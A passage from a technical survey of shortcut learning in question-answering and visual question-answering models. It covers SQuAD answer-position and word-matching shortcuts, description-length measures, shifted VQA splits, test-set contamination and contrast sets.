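Unlike the rule, PosOnly can also be used with the full training set, where no single rule describes the answers. Trained on that set, Learned-Mixin with PosOnly changed F1 by at most 1.2 points at any relative position, usually lowering it. On development questions that share no word with the passage, it raised F1 from 67.11% to 80.44%. There are only 15 such questions, so the gain is equivalent to two more correct answers. Shinoda and colleagues call the result unreliable for this reason.

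Fully trained BERT has a mild version of the same weakness. It scores at least 90% when the nearest overlapping word is one or two words from the answer, but about 82% when it is three or more words away. Distant answers are rarer in training, but they might also be harder to find. To check for differences in difficulty, Mikula and colleagues compared how well SQuAD's human annotators did on examples with and without seven suspected cues, including distance from question words. Only answer length made a considerable difference to people, which suggests that distance affects models for a reason other than difficulty.

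In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined five of the most downloaded SQuAD models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and several they had trained themselves. All of the models relied on five shortcuts, including distance from question words. Answer position was not one of the five, which is consistent with BERT scoring equally well on first-sentence and later answers after training on all of SQuAD.

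Testing on another dataset may not reveal the distance shortcut. Relative positions cluster around zero in NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, as they do in SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues compared the models' ranking by score on each dataset with their ranking by reliance on question-word distance, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Test dataset | τ with the distance ranking |
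|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 0.82 |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 |
| NewsQA | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions | 0.29 |
| SearchQA | 0.13 |

The ordinary in-domain score ranks the models by robustness to shortcuts about as well as scores on the best of the other datasets, and much better than scores on the worst. The model with the top NewsQA or Natural Questions score can depend on shortcuts 23% more than the most robust model, on average over all five shortcuts.

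A model can score better on other datasets while relying more on the shortcut. Mikula and colleagues trained BERT with confidence regularisation, which makes a model less sure of its answers to examples that are easy for a bias model. When they used it against the question-word distance cue, F1 rose by an average of 2.8 points on three other datasets and by 7.5 on Natural Questions. But the measured difference in performance between examples with and without the cue also grew by 1.1 points.

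### Training where three shortcuts agree

Each split so far isolates one cue, but an ordinary SQuAD question often offers several. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* asks which one a model picks up when it could use any of them. In a Japanese summary of the work, *質問応答モデルはどのショートカットを優先して学習するか？* (篠田, 菅原 and 相澤, 2024), the same three researchers give the conditions under which each shortcut works:

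- Answer position takes the answer from the first sentence. It fails if the answer is in a later one.
- Word matching takes the answer from the sentence most similar to the question, meaning the one that shares the longest unbroken run of words with it. It fails if the answer is in another sentence.
- Type matching works out from the question what kind of name, date or number to look for, and picks one from the passage. It fails if the passage contains two or more items of the answer's type. The study leaves out answers that do not belong to any such type.

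The training set contains only examples on which all three shortcuts work, while the test sets contain examples on which only one works. The difference can be seen in invented passages that all answer the question "When did the gallery close?" with "1998".

| Passage | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gallery closed in 1998. Lind then moved to Bergen. | works | works | works |
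| It shut in 1998. Lind had opened the gallery in 1971. | works | fails | fails |
| Lind was born in 1940. The gallery closed in 1998. | fails | works | fails |
| The gallery was in Oslo. It shut in 1998. | fails | fails | works |

A model trained only on passages like the first could rely on any of the three shortcuts or on the meaning of the sentence, and its answers on the other passages show which. For example, if it answers "1998" for the second and "1940" for the third, it has probably learned to look in the first sentence.

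In ordinary training data, a model might favour a shortcut because it works more often. Here each shortcut works on every training example, so frequency cannot explain a preference. *Which Shortcut Solution* takes this approach from work on images. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained classifiers on images where several cues predicted the label equally well. On photographs of faces, three kinds of network tended to rely on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

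Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on SQuAD and Natural Questions, using five random seeds and testing the models repeatedly during training. Among examples where only one shortcut worked, accuracy was highest throughout training when that shortcut was position. Accuracy was even higher when a second shortcut also worked, so the models had learned to use a combination of cues, not just position.

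The test assumes that the three kinds of test example would be equally hard for a model that used no shortcut. If position-only questions were easier for other reasons, models would also score higher on them. The shape of the loss around each solution is consistent with a preference for the position shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on examples where only one shortcut worked, then measured how the loss on the all-shortcut data changed as they moved the weights in two random directions. The basin around the position solution was deeper and flatter, so many nearby settings of the weights fit the data almost as well. Two random directions are a very small sample of the ways a network can change, so this is supporting evidence at most.

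### Description length as a measure of ease

To measure how much easier one shortcut is to learn than another, which the order of learning does not show, Shinoda and colleagues estimated the minimum description length of the answers. They used a procedure described in Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the questions and passages, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits the answers in blocks. After each block, both train the same model from scratch on everything sent so far, and that model determines the code for the next block. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so answers the model predicts well take fewer bits.

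An invented dataset of 16 questions, split into blocks of 4, 4 and 8, shows how to read the result. Each question has eight possible answers. Before training, the model gives each answer a probability of 1/8, so an answer takes 3 bits to encode. The table compares a shortcut the model learns quickly with one it learns slowly.

| Block | Quickly learned shortcut | Slowly learned shortcut |
|---|---|---|
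| First 4 questions | p = 1/8, 12 bits | p = 1/8, 12 bits |
| Next 4 | p = 1/2, 4 bits | p = 1/4, 8 bits |
| Last 8 | p = 0.9, 1.2 bits | p = 1/2, 8 bits |
| Total | 17.2 bits | 28 bits |

Without any learning, the total would be 48 bits. Two shortcuts can reach the same final accuracy but have different totals if one requires more examples. Voita and Titov found such a case when they trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. In the lowest layer, accuracy was slightly higher for arbitrary tags than for real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the arbitrary tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones.

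Each shortcut's estimate comes from a subset on which only that shortcut works. The SQuAD subsets have 1,400 examples each, and the Natural Questions subsets have 4,000 each. The table gives averages in kilobits.

| Dataset | Shortcut that works | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| Natural Questions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
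| Natural Questions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Natural Questions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |

With BERT on SQuAD, the position shortcut's 4.65 kilobits for 1,400 answers is about 3.3 bits per answer. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% for the correct answer, averaged over all blocks, including the early ones, when the model had learned almost nothing. For type matching, the figures are 4.1 bits and about 6%. A model that has mastered type matching can pick out the exact answer, while the position shortcut only identifies which sentence to search. Type matching still has the longer description on SQuAD, presumably because 1,400 examples are too few to learn it well.

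Position has the shortest description, and is therefore the easiest shortcut, in three of the four comparisons. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching is shorter by about half a kilobit. Shinoda and colleagues attribute this to how readily RoBERTa learns word matching on that dataset. The difference between position and word matching for BERT on SQuAD is also small, at 0.29 kilobits, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.24 across seeds. On Natural Questions, position needs little more than half as many bits as the other shortcuts with either model.

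The measure also depends on the model and the number of examples, as well as the shortcut. RoBERTa has shorter descriptions than BERT in every row, probably because of its better general ability. The totals for the two datasets are not comparable because they come from different numbers of examples.

### How many exceptions a training set needs

All these training sets are extreme because the shortcut works on every example. Shinoda and colleagues also trained models on mixed sets of 5,000 questions, varying the share of anti-shortcut examples, where the shortcut fails. They tested each model separately on examples where the shortcut worked and on anti-shortcut examples. With no anti-shortcut examples in training, models did significantly worse on the anti-shortcut tests for every shortcut.

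For position, the two scores met when about 70% of the training examples were anti-shortcut. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion. The researchers conclude that changing the mix of examples is not enough to counter these two shortcuts.

The most easily learned shortcut needed the fewest exceptions, which is surprising because one might expect it to be the hardest to prevent. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether a model's use of a feature depends both on how easily the model can extract it and on the evidence for it in the training data. Perhaps when a cue is easy to recognise, its failures are also easy to detect. The position results would fit this explanation, but three shortcuts on one dataset are too few to establish it.

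The remaining gap for word and type matching may have a simpler explanation. A passage with two dates gives a model more chances to pick the wrong one, even if it interprets the question correctly, so such examples could remain harder however many of them the training set contained. The annotators Mikula and colleagues studied did about equally well whether or not a passage had many names or dates of the right type, so the examples are not noticeably harder for people, though they may still be harder for BERT.

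Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this difficulty in an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* They made two versions of each of several thousand SQuAD examples. In one pair of versions, the harder passage contains another item of the answer's type and the easier one does not. This let them change the share of shortcut examples without changing the topics or size of the training set. BiDAF's F1 on the harder versions fell from 69% to 55% as the share of easier versions in training rose from 0% to 90%. The test questions stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall. Even with equal numbers of both versions in training, BiDAF and BERT scored much higher on the easier ones.

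Lai and colleagues also found that BERT reached an F1 of 90% on the training data after 250 steps with the easier versions and 350 with the harder ones. Their explanation is that models learn the shortcut examples first and are then less likely to learn anything more demanding.

These results also bear on how extreme a training split should be. In the 5,000-question experiment, the effect of the position shortcut disappeared at about 70% exceptions, and full SQuAD is close to that point, at 67.7%. A split with an intermediate share of exceptions would be closer to the conditions under which most models train and would give debiasing methods some examples to learn from. Testing several shares would be better still, because the right one depends on the shortcut and probably on the model and the amount of data.

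For position, models trained on half shortcut and half anti-shortcut examples still did better on the shortcut half, so an equal mix is not necessarily neutral. Even at the crossing point, equal scores do not prove that a model ignores position, because a weak preference for the first sentence could offset some other difference between the two kinds of question. Mikula and colleagues balanced the full SQuAD by repeating examples from the smaller group until both groups were the same size. This was the only one of the three methods they compared that consistently reduced the targeted bias, but it often increased reliance on other cues.

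On RACE and ReClor, two multiple-choice datasets, models ended up relying more on words that correlate with correct options than on word overlap between an option and the passage. On RACE, the scores met at 80% anti-shortcut examples for the word-correlation shortcut and 90% for the overlap shortcut.

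## Applying the splits to models pretrained on other data

VQA-CP and the first-sentence split work only if the evaluator controls what the model has learned beforehand. A current vision-language model, which joins an image encoder to a large language model, has already trained on huge collections of text and images. If those collections included public question-answering datasets, the model may know the answers that the split withholds from training, or may even have seen the test questions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* notes that tests such as VQA-CP target shortcuts rather than leakage from web-scale pretraining, and that their test sets are public.

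### Test questions in public training data

VQA-CP v2 redivides the merged training and validation sets of VQA v2. Its test set has 219,928 questions, more than the 214,354 in the official validation set, so at least 5,574 must come from the official training set. If the test set draws on both sets in proportion to their size, about 148,000 of its questions, or two thirds, are official training questions. VQA-VS divides the same pool at random, so about 111,000 of its 164,264 test questions should also be official training questions.

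The other two designs avoid this overlap. VQA-CounterExamples takes its questions only from the VQA v2 validation set, and GQA-OOD takes its questions from GQA's evaluation sets. A model tuned only on the official training sets has not been trained on these questions, unless its pretraining data included them.

### Tuning on VQA v2 and testing on VQA-CP

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google vision-language model, on the VQA v2 training set and tested it on nine other datasets, including VQA-CP and VQA-CounterExamples. They mainly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. They also compared several methods meant to make tuning more robust, including WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after tuning, and SPD, which limits how far some layers can move from their original weights.

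| PaliGemma-3B | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP test | VQA-CounterExamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 54.42 | 54.29 | 30.68 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 86.29 | 86.21 | 71.73 |
| LoRA with WiSE-FT | 71.36 | 70.89 | 48.74 |
| LoRA with SPD | 87.39 | 87.27 | 73.52 |

The VQA-CP score is always within half a point of the VQA v2 score, whereas UpDn scored about 24 points lower when it was trained on VQA-CP's own training set. Huang and colleagues classify VQA-CP as a shift in answers. But the VQA v2 training data contain both "white" and "black" answers to "what color is the" questions, so there is hardly any shift left for a model tuned on them, and its VQA-CP score is in effect a second VQA v2 score.

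Seeing the test questions in training seems to have mattered less. Ordinary tuning raised accuracy by 31.9 points on both sets, whereas accuracy should have risen more on VQA-CP if the model had memorised many of its answers. This comparison would miss leakage that affected both sets, though. When Huang and colleagues tuned all the weights on a tenth of the data, the model reached 95.80% on the VQA v2 validation sample but averaged only 60.73% on the six test sets most similar to VQA v2, where ordinary LoRA averaged 75.08%. This gap looks suspicious because exposure to the validation answers could produce it, although the paper does not report any such exposure.

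The results on VQA-CounterExamples are more informative, because these questions are not in the training set. They make up 29.5% of the validation set, so we can calculate the accuracy on the rest. PaliGemma scored about 34 points lower on the counterexamples than on the other questions before tuning on VQA v2, and about 21 points lower afterwards, so tuning reduced a weakness that was already present. UpDn scored 42 points lower on the counterexamples. The tuned scores may be slightly too high, since Huang and colleagues selected their models using the validation set, which includes the counterexamples.

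They also tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of the GQA training data. Accuracy rose from 41.44% to 67.00% on GQA and from 29.33% to 53.97% on GQA-OOD, so the difference between the two hardly changed. Because they report one GQA-OOD score rather than separate scores for common and rare answers, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from a preference for common answers.

### Prompting without training on the split

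Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, but training answers can still enter through the examples in the prompt or other parts of the system. In *OAD-Promoter*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared methods that describe an image in words and give a language model that description, the question and some worked examples. The table gives the few-shot results, including scores on OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge. "Debiased" means they added both Learned-Mixin+H and CSS. The VQA v2 scores come from a separate comparison in the same paper, in which all the methods used GPT-3.

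| Method | VQA v2 | VQA-CP | VQA-CP, debiased | OKVQA | OKVQA, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICa | 56.10 | 41.90 | 46.87 | 48.01 | 46.06 |
| Prophet | 58.37 | 53.41 | 55.31 | 61.11 | 57.28 |
| GRACE | 58.07 | 57.35 | 61.37 | 60.32 | 60.15 |
| OAD-Promoter | 57.96 | 56.47 | – | 60.04 | – |

PICa scores 14 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2, and GRACE scores less than one point lower. If PICa's worked examples came from the VQA-CP training set, the prompt would include that set's misleading answers, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

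Debiasing raises scores on VQA-CP but lowers them on OKVQA. Xu and colleagues take the drop on OKVQA as evidence that language models exploit language bias. It could equally mean that debiasing removes useful knowledge, since knowing what is usually true helps answer questions that require outside knowledge. With debiasing, GRACE also scores three points higher on VQA-CP than its ordinary version does on VQA v2. The debiased models trained on VQA-CP showed a similar pattern on yes/no questions, where reversing the prior was a likely cause.

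OAD-Promoter also has a possible leak. It uses a small UpDn model to help choose stored examples for the prompt. Xu and colleagues pretrained this model on VQA v2 and another dataset, and removed only the images that occur in the OKVQA test set. Many VQA-CP test questions presumably remained in the pretraining data. What UpDn learned from those questions can affect the prompt, although UpDn does not give the final answer.

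Switching to a stronger language model made little difference. OAD-Promoter scored 53.94% on VQA-CP with LLaVA-1.5 and 55.93% with GPT-4. On GQA-OOD, it scored 48.93% and 50.21%, respectively. Xu and colleagues take the GPT-4 result on GQA-OOD, the highest in their comparison, as a sign of a better capacity for handling shifts. But it beats the next best by only 0.01 points, less than the roughly 0.04 points that a single question in the GQA-OOD test-dev set is worth. It is also lower than the 54.6% that LXMERT reached after training on GQA. The descriptions may leave out details that the questions ask about.

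A prompted model can also score low because its answers are in the wrong format. In the FRAMES-VQA experiments, LLaVA-7B scored 3.27% on VQA v2 before tuning and 72.49% after tuning on a tenth of the data. Always answering "yes" scored 29.66% on the original VQA dataset, so the 3.27% almost certainly reflects wrongly formatted answers rather than an inability to interpret the images.

### Measuring priors that come from pretraining

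An evaluator who cannot control the training data can still test for a language prior by hiding the image. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) tests three recent open models this way on CompHall, a benchmark of compositional questions with a chance score of 33.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.6% with the real image and 46.8% with a plain gray one. On a separate set of 500 questions about parts and wholes, the score with one prompt wording was 93.2% with the image and 94.4% without it, so a high score on such questions is not evidence that the model used the image.

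Another approach alters the image so that it contradicts common knowledge. The test needs no special training set, because the evaluator can assume that the model has learned the usual fact somewhere. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked leading models of the time to count things such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. Average accuracy across seven kinds of image, including animals, logos and game boards, was 17.05%. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, so the models could count better than their first answers suggested. The background was apparently triggering the remembered number. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but accuracy fell again when the reasoning went beyond a certain length.

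*CounterCount* (2026), a related benchmark on counting parts such as ears and wheels, attributes such biases to priors that carry over from the language model inside a vision-language system into the system's answers about images. The prior in VQA-CP is different because a model learns it from the answer frequencies of one dataset. Re-splitting that dataset would not remove the association between Adidas and three stripes.

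### A bias that differs from model to model

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, found another kind of answer bias in eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 670 GQA questions about whether two things in an image have the same colour or material. Five models were biased towards "different" and three towards "same". Qwen3.5 was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched, while InternVL3.5 was right on 51.8% and 76.2% respectively.

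About three quarters of the pairs differ, which favours Qwen3.5. These accuracies let us calculate what would happen with other proportions:

| Share of pairs that differ | Qwen3.5 | InternVL3.5 | Always answers "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (as in the test) | 79% | 58% | 75% |
| 50% | 61% | 64% | 50% |
| 25% | 43% | 70% | 25% |

Qwen3.5 was the most accurate of the eight models on the actual test, but it fell behind InternVL3.5 when the pairs were evenly divided. Shifted splits produced the same reversal in older models, but here the preference is a property of the model rather than of a known training set. A debiasing method that favoured "same" would help Qwen3.5 and hurt InternVL3.5.

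The models' answers also depend on how a question is worded. When Wu and Latecki asked about the same pair twice, once with "same" and once with "different", the models' two answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of the questions on average.

Poor vision does not seem to be the main cause. On 600 questions with annotated object locations, cropping and enlarging the two objects raised average accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%. Asking the model to describe each object separately, then comparing the descriptions with a fixed rule, gave 83.8%. These results count against the assumption behind grounding methods such as HINT that directing a model to the right regions will correct its answers.

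Wu and Latecki gave seven of the models their own descriptions of the objects and asked the original question again. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points when the image was included and by 15.0 points when it was left out. The models had needed the image to produce those descriptions, but they were more likely to return to their default answer when the image accompanied the repeated question.

The models may have trained on these questions, even though the questions were held out from the development of the method. The experiment also cannot show whether each preference arose in pretraining or in later tuning.

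### Grouping SQuAD questions by answer position

For text, an evaluator can group questions by answer position and test an existing model on each group, without training it on a biased subset as Ko and colleagues did. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* does this with SQuAD-PosQ, a version of SQuAD in which a model has to retrieve the passage that answers each question. Scores are higher when the right passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. The paper also includes FineWeb-PosQ, which uses longer web passages and questions written by a language model.

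| Retrieval model | SQuAD-PosQ, answer in first 100 characters | SQuAD-PosQ, after first 500 | FineWeb-PosQ, beginning | FineWeb-PosQ, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 76.62 | 79.49 | 89.56 | 88.80 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 85.19 | 71.10 | 86.09 | 82.09 |
| bge-m3, one vector per passage | 84.47 | 74.61 | 88.64 | 80.35 |
| bge-m3, many vectors per passage | 89.88 | 86.36 | 92.08 | 86.66 |
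| NV-embed-v2 | 93.04 | 90.72 | 87.35 | 88.10 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 93.53 | 94.52 | 95.18 | 94.66 |

Most models that compress a passage into one vector do worse when the answer comes late in the passage. BM25, which ignores word positions, does slightly better on late answers in SQuAD-PosQ, so those questions are not harder to match to their passages by words alone. The reranker, which processes the question and passage together, is almost unaffected by answer position.

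Contamination is a concern here too. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* warns that many retrieval models have probably trained on SQuAD, which is one reason it adds FineWeb-PosQ. NV-embed-v2 scores far above BM25 on SQuAD-PosQ but slightly below it on FineWeb-PosQ. Prior exposure to SQuAD could explain this, but so could FineWeb-PosQ's longer passages.

When questions are grouped by answer position, those with early answers may also differ in other ways from those with late answers. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) rules this out by moving the same evidence sentence to different places in a document. All the models tested gave lower relevance scores when the evidence came later. The effect was among the strongest in a version of the Contriever model trained on MS MARCO, the dataset in which Hofstätter and colleagues found answers concentrated near the beginning.

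Unlike these tests, the experiment by Yu and colleagues shows when a model acquired its preference, because they tuned the same pretrained model on datasets that differed only in the position of the evidence. Before tuning, BERT-type models leaned slightly towards the beginning of a document, and models that read from left to right leaned towards the end. Tuning largely overrode these tendencies. On SQuAD-PosQ, the left-to-right model Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on the earliest answers after tuning with evidence at the beginning and 0.415 after tuning with evidence at the end. On the latest answers, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. Any earlier exposure to SQuAD was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the reversal.

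Yu and colleagues measure sensitivity to position as one minus the ratio of the lowest group score to the highest, so 0 means no difference between groups. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.395 after training on beginnings, 0.409 after training on ends and 0.068 after training on an even mix. The same formula gives about 0.17 for text-embedding-3-large and 0.06 for BM25. BM25 cannot prefer any position, so a value near 0.06 may reflect differences between the questions. The evenly trained Qwen3-0.6B is close to that value and so shows little sign of position bias. BERT still scored 0.136 after training on the even mix.

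## What the designs share, where they differ, and what a score can prove

All seven designs select or rearrange examples from existing datasets and score only whether the final answer is right. They differ in which data the builders altered and which controls they included.

| Design | Feature tied to the answer | Data altered | Training bias at test time | Validation set | In-domain test of the same model | Equal-size control | Shortcuts covered |
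|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | Question type | Training and test | Roughly reversed | None | Only if users hold out training questions | Sizes nearly match, but test questions differ | 1 |
| GQA-OOD | Kind of answer and main object | Validation and test | Exceptions only | Shifted | Yes | Not needed | 1 |
| VQA-CounterExamples | Question words and detected objects | Test | Exceptions only | None | Yes | Not needed | 1.12 million rules, scored together |
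| VQA-VS | Question type, keywords, objects and combinations | Test | Exceptions only | In-domain | Yes | Not needed | 9 |
| SQuAD, first-sentence answers | Sentence with the answer | Training | Removed | None | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| SQuAD, relative position | Distance to the nearest question word | Training | Removed | None | Yes | No | 1 |
| SQuAD, three agreeing shortcuts | Sentence position, word matching, answer type | Training and test | Removed for one or more shortcuts | None | Possible, on examples where all three work | Not needed | 3 |

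"Exceptions only" means the shifted test keeps only the questions whose answers go against the bias. A model that avoids common answers scores higher on these questions but lower on the ordinary ones scored alongside them. "Removed" means the test answers are no longer limited to the positions or shortcuts used in training. When the same trained model answers both groups of test questions, the equal-size control is unnecessary, but the groups may differ in difficulty.

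### What a large drop shows

A large drop is good evidence that a model used the bias if neither a smaller training set nor harder test questions can explain it. The first-sentence split rules out both explanations because it compares models trained on the same number of examples and tested on the same questions. The conclusion applies only to a model trained on the first-sentence training set, since BERT showed no such weakness after ordinary training.

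The drop also doesn't show why the model fell back on the bias. Reich and Schultz point out that the object a question is about is often missing from a VQA model's input, both in training and at test time. The model then has to guess, and its guesses will tend to follow the training answers even though it hasn't ignored any evidence it was given.

### Four explanations of a small drop

A small drop may mean that the model does not use the bias, but it may also mean that the model uses the bias in reverse, uses another shortcut, or fits the training data so poorly that it has learned little.

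Testing the same trained model on in-domain data can reveal a reversed bias, as it did for the random-image regularizer on VQA-CP, but only if those data contain the original bias at full strength.

The same test also detects a poor fit, but then the in-domain and shifted scores are both low, as they were for Learned-Mixin on GQA-OOD.

Excluding other shortcuts requires more tests, each aimed at a different feature. The classifier that Dancette and colleagues built from their mined rules scored about 22.5% on the VQA-CP v2 test set, compared with 15.95% for a blind network. The rules presumably came from VQA-CP's own training data, since rules from VQA v2 should have scored closer to their usual 42%. A network given only the image scored 19.31%. These scores are low, but they show that some shortcuts still work on VQA-CP.

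Shinoda and colleagues' SQuAD models learned a mixture of shortcuts, so a test of answer position alone would have missed some of them. RoBERTa did better than BERT on examples where all three shortcuts failed, so it had apparently learned something beyond those three, although no finite set of tests can rule out every shortcut.

If the other three explanations fail, the remaining one is that the model does not use the bias. Mistakes that favor common answers can still be evidence against this. Kervadec and colleagues took a correct rare answer as a sign of reasoning, and a common answer given where a rare one was correct as a sign of bias. By these labels, LXMERT seemed to reason on questions that asked it to verify a statement, choose between options or combine conditions. It relied more on bias in comparisons and open questions, although comparisons made up only 1% of the questions with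 rare answers. The labels are only estimates, since a lucky guess or another shortcut can also produce a correct rare answer.

### Two models with the same shifted score

An invented example shows how much the in-domain score adds. Suppose the answer to a type of yes/no question is "yes" in 80% of the training data but only 20% of the shifted test. Model A recognises the answer in 68% of the images and guesses "yes" or "no" with equal probability for the rest. Model B recognises it in 20% and answers "no" for the rest. The table adds two other models and a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

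| Model | In-domain (80% "yes") | Even test (50% "yes") | Shifted test (20% "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recognises 68%, tosses a coin for the rest | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| B: recognises 20%, answers "no" for the rest | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| Ordinary: recognises 68%, answers "yes" for the rest | 93.6% | 84% | 74.4% |
| Weak: recognises 20%, tosses a coin for the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A and B tie on the shifted test, but A scores 48 points higher in-domain. B's score on the shifted test comes mostly from answering "no". The weak model's score does not drop under the shift, so a ranking by smallest drop would place it level with A.

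### Disputed choices

Builders can reverse the training distribution or even it out. Reversal makes reliance on the prior easier to detect, since the ordinary model loses 19.2 points on the reversed test and 9.6 on the even one. But reversal also rewards B for its tendency to answer "no", which does no better than chance on the even test. A and the ordinary model score the same on the even test, so readers also need the in-domain score to see that the ordinary model uses the prior. An even test is also hard to build for open questions, because the builders would have to discard most questions with common answers.

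A second dispute is whether to create an extreme bias or look for naturally rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues argue that artificial shifts do not reflect real-world tendencies and encourage methods that work only in one setting. A method trained on natural data has to cope with the bias itself instead of benefiting from cleaned data. The case for extreme bias is that it produces large effects and lets researchers test every model on the same questions. Ko and colleagues also want models to learn to read properly even when every training answer is in the same sentence.

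Natural and extreme data don't show how the effect changes between the two, so *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, the VQA-VS paper, varies the share of training questions with common answers while keeping the total number fixed. As this share rose, UpDn's accuracy on rare answers fell substantially. Its accuracy on common answers levelled off once they made up 30% of the training questions, so adding more beyond that point mainly hurt accuracy on rare answers.

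Researchers also disagree about whether a method may be designed around the bias that the benchmark tests. A developer who has found a bias has good reason to use that knowledge, and the sentence-level prior in the first-sentence experiment shows how much it can help. Critics object that success with a known bias is weak evidence that a method can handle unknown ones. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* gives the example of unshuffling, which can divide the training data by many features but scores highest on VQA-CP when it uses the true question types. The same technique might reduce other biases, but results on VQA-CP could not show whether it does.

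PosOnly is an intermediate case because its designers specify only that overlapping words matter. A benchmark could allow this kind of information if researchers reported what they gave each method and also tested the method on a bias they had given it no information about.

A shifted validation set raises a similar problem, because it shows developers what kind of shift to expect. VQA-VS omits one for this reason. GQA-OOD includes one so that researchers need not tune on the test set or on a training sample that lacks the shift. One compromise would be a validation set with a different shift from the test set. Developers could then check for general robustness without learning which answers will be more common in the test set, but a method might need different settings for the two shifts.

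The last dispute is whether using a prior is a fault if the same prior holds in deployment. Ko and colleagues say that models should not learn position bias even if it raises the test score, because nobody can guarantee that real data will have the same distribution. But when a banana is unclear in an image, yellow is a sensible guess for its color. In the invented example, the ordinary model is more accurate than A if more than half of the answers in deployment are "yes" and less accurate if fewer than half are, so one cannot say which is better without knowing the deployment data.

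Using the prior is reasonable when a model cannot tell the answer from the image and the prior is reliable, but it causes avoidable mistakes when the image is enough for the model to answer. A shifted test counts both kinds of error the same way, so separating them requires a test of whether the model's answer responds to what is in the image.

### Changing one input at a time

A counterfactual pair consists of an example and a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. A contrast set contains one or more such altered versions of a test example. The balanced pairs in VQA v2 are similar, but use two different photographs instead of a photograph and an edited copy. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, because any rule that ignores the changed part gets at least one version wrong.

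*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) makes contrast sets for GQA by changing the questions. A program can work out the new answers from GQA's image annotations. Given "Is there a fence near the puddle?" (answer "yes"), the program picks an object that isn't in the image, such as a wall, and produces "Is there a wall near the puddle?" (answer "no"). The program handles six question templates, which cover about 29,000 validation questions, or 22% of the total.

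| Answered by | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| MAC | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | 83.9% | 67.2% |

People were tested on a sample of 553 pairs, and most of their four-point drop was due to errors in the image annotations. The two models' drops of 13 and 17 points are therefore too large to blame mainly on bad questions. On the two templates that ask about the relation between two objects, such as whether one is left of the other, MAC fell from 71% to 38% and from 85% to 44%. Scores below 50% on yes/no questions suggest that MAC often repeated its original answer.

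Altered questions share a weakness with VQA-CP. When the original answer is "yes" or "no", the new answer is always the opposite, so a model that reversed its usual answers would do well on the altered questions alone. Bitton and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every altered version correctly. Reversing answers does not improve consistency. LXMERT's consistency was 63.4% with one altered version per question and 46.1% with up to five, although its accuracy on the altered questions hardly changed.

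Researchers can also train for a contrast set. When Bitton and colleagues added 80,000 altered questions to the training data, accuracy on the contrast sets rose to 68.4% for MAC and 77.2% for LXMERT, while accuracy on the original questions fell by at most 1.3 points. Results were similar when they removed an equal number of original questions, so the larger training set did not explain the gain. But the new training questions follow the same six templates as the test, so the models may have learned these kinds of change rather than learning to use the image more generally.

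### Where a split and a counterfactual test disagree

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, compared shifted splits with a test that changes the image content. They argue that a correct answer should require both sound reasoning and grounding in the relevant part of the image. If a shifted test met this requirement, almost no correct answers would be badly grounded. They checked this with FPVG, which classifies each answer as well or badly grounded based on the model's reliance on the image regions relevant to the question.

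Reich and Schultz also built a new test, GQA-AUG, from questions whose answer is the name of an object in the image. The models in this experiment receive a list of objects, each represented by its location and by word vectors for its name and attributes, so Reich and Schultz only had to replace the relevant vectors to change a cat into a dog. The question stays the same, and the correct answer changes from "cat" to "dog". They created up to ten versions of each of 16,000 questions, 156,000 in all.

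Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the share of correct answers that were badly grounded, calculated from their results.

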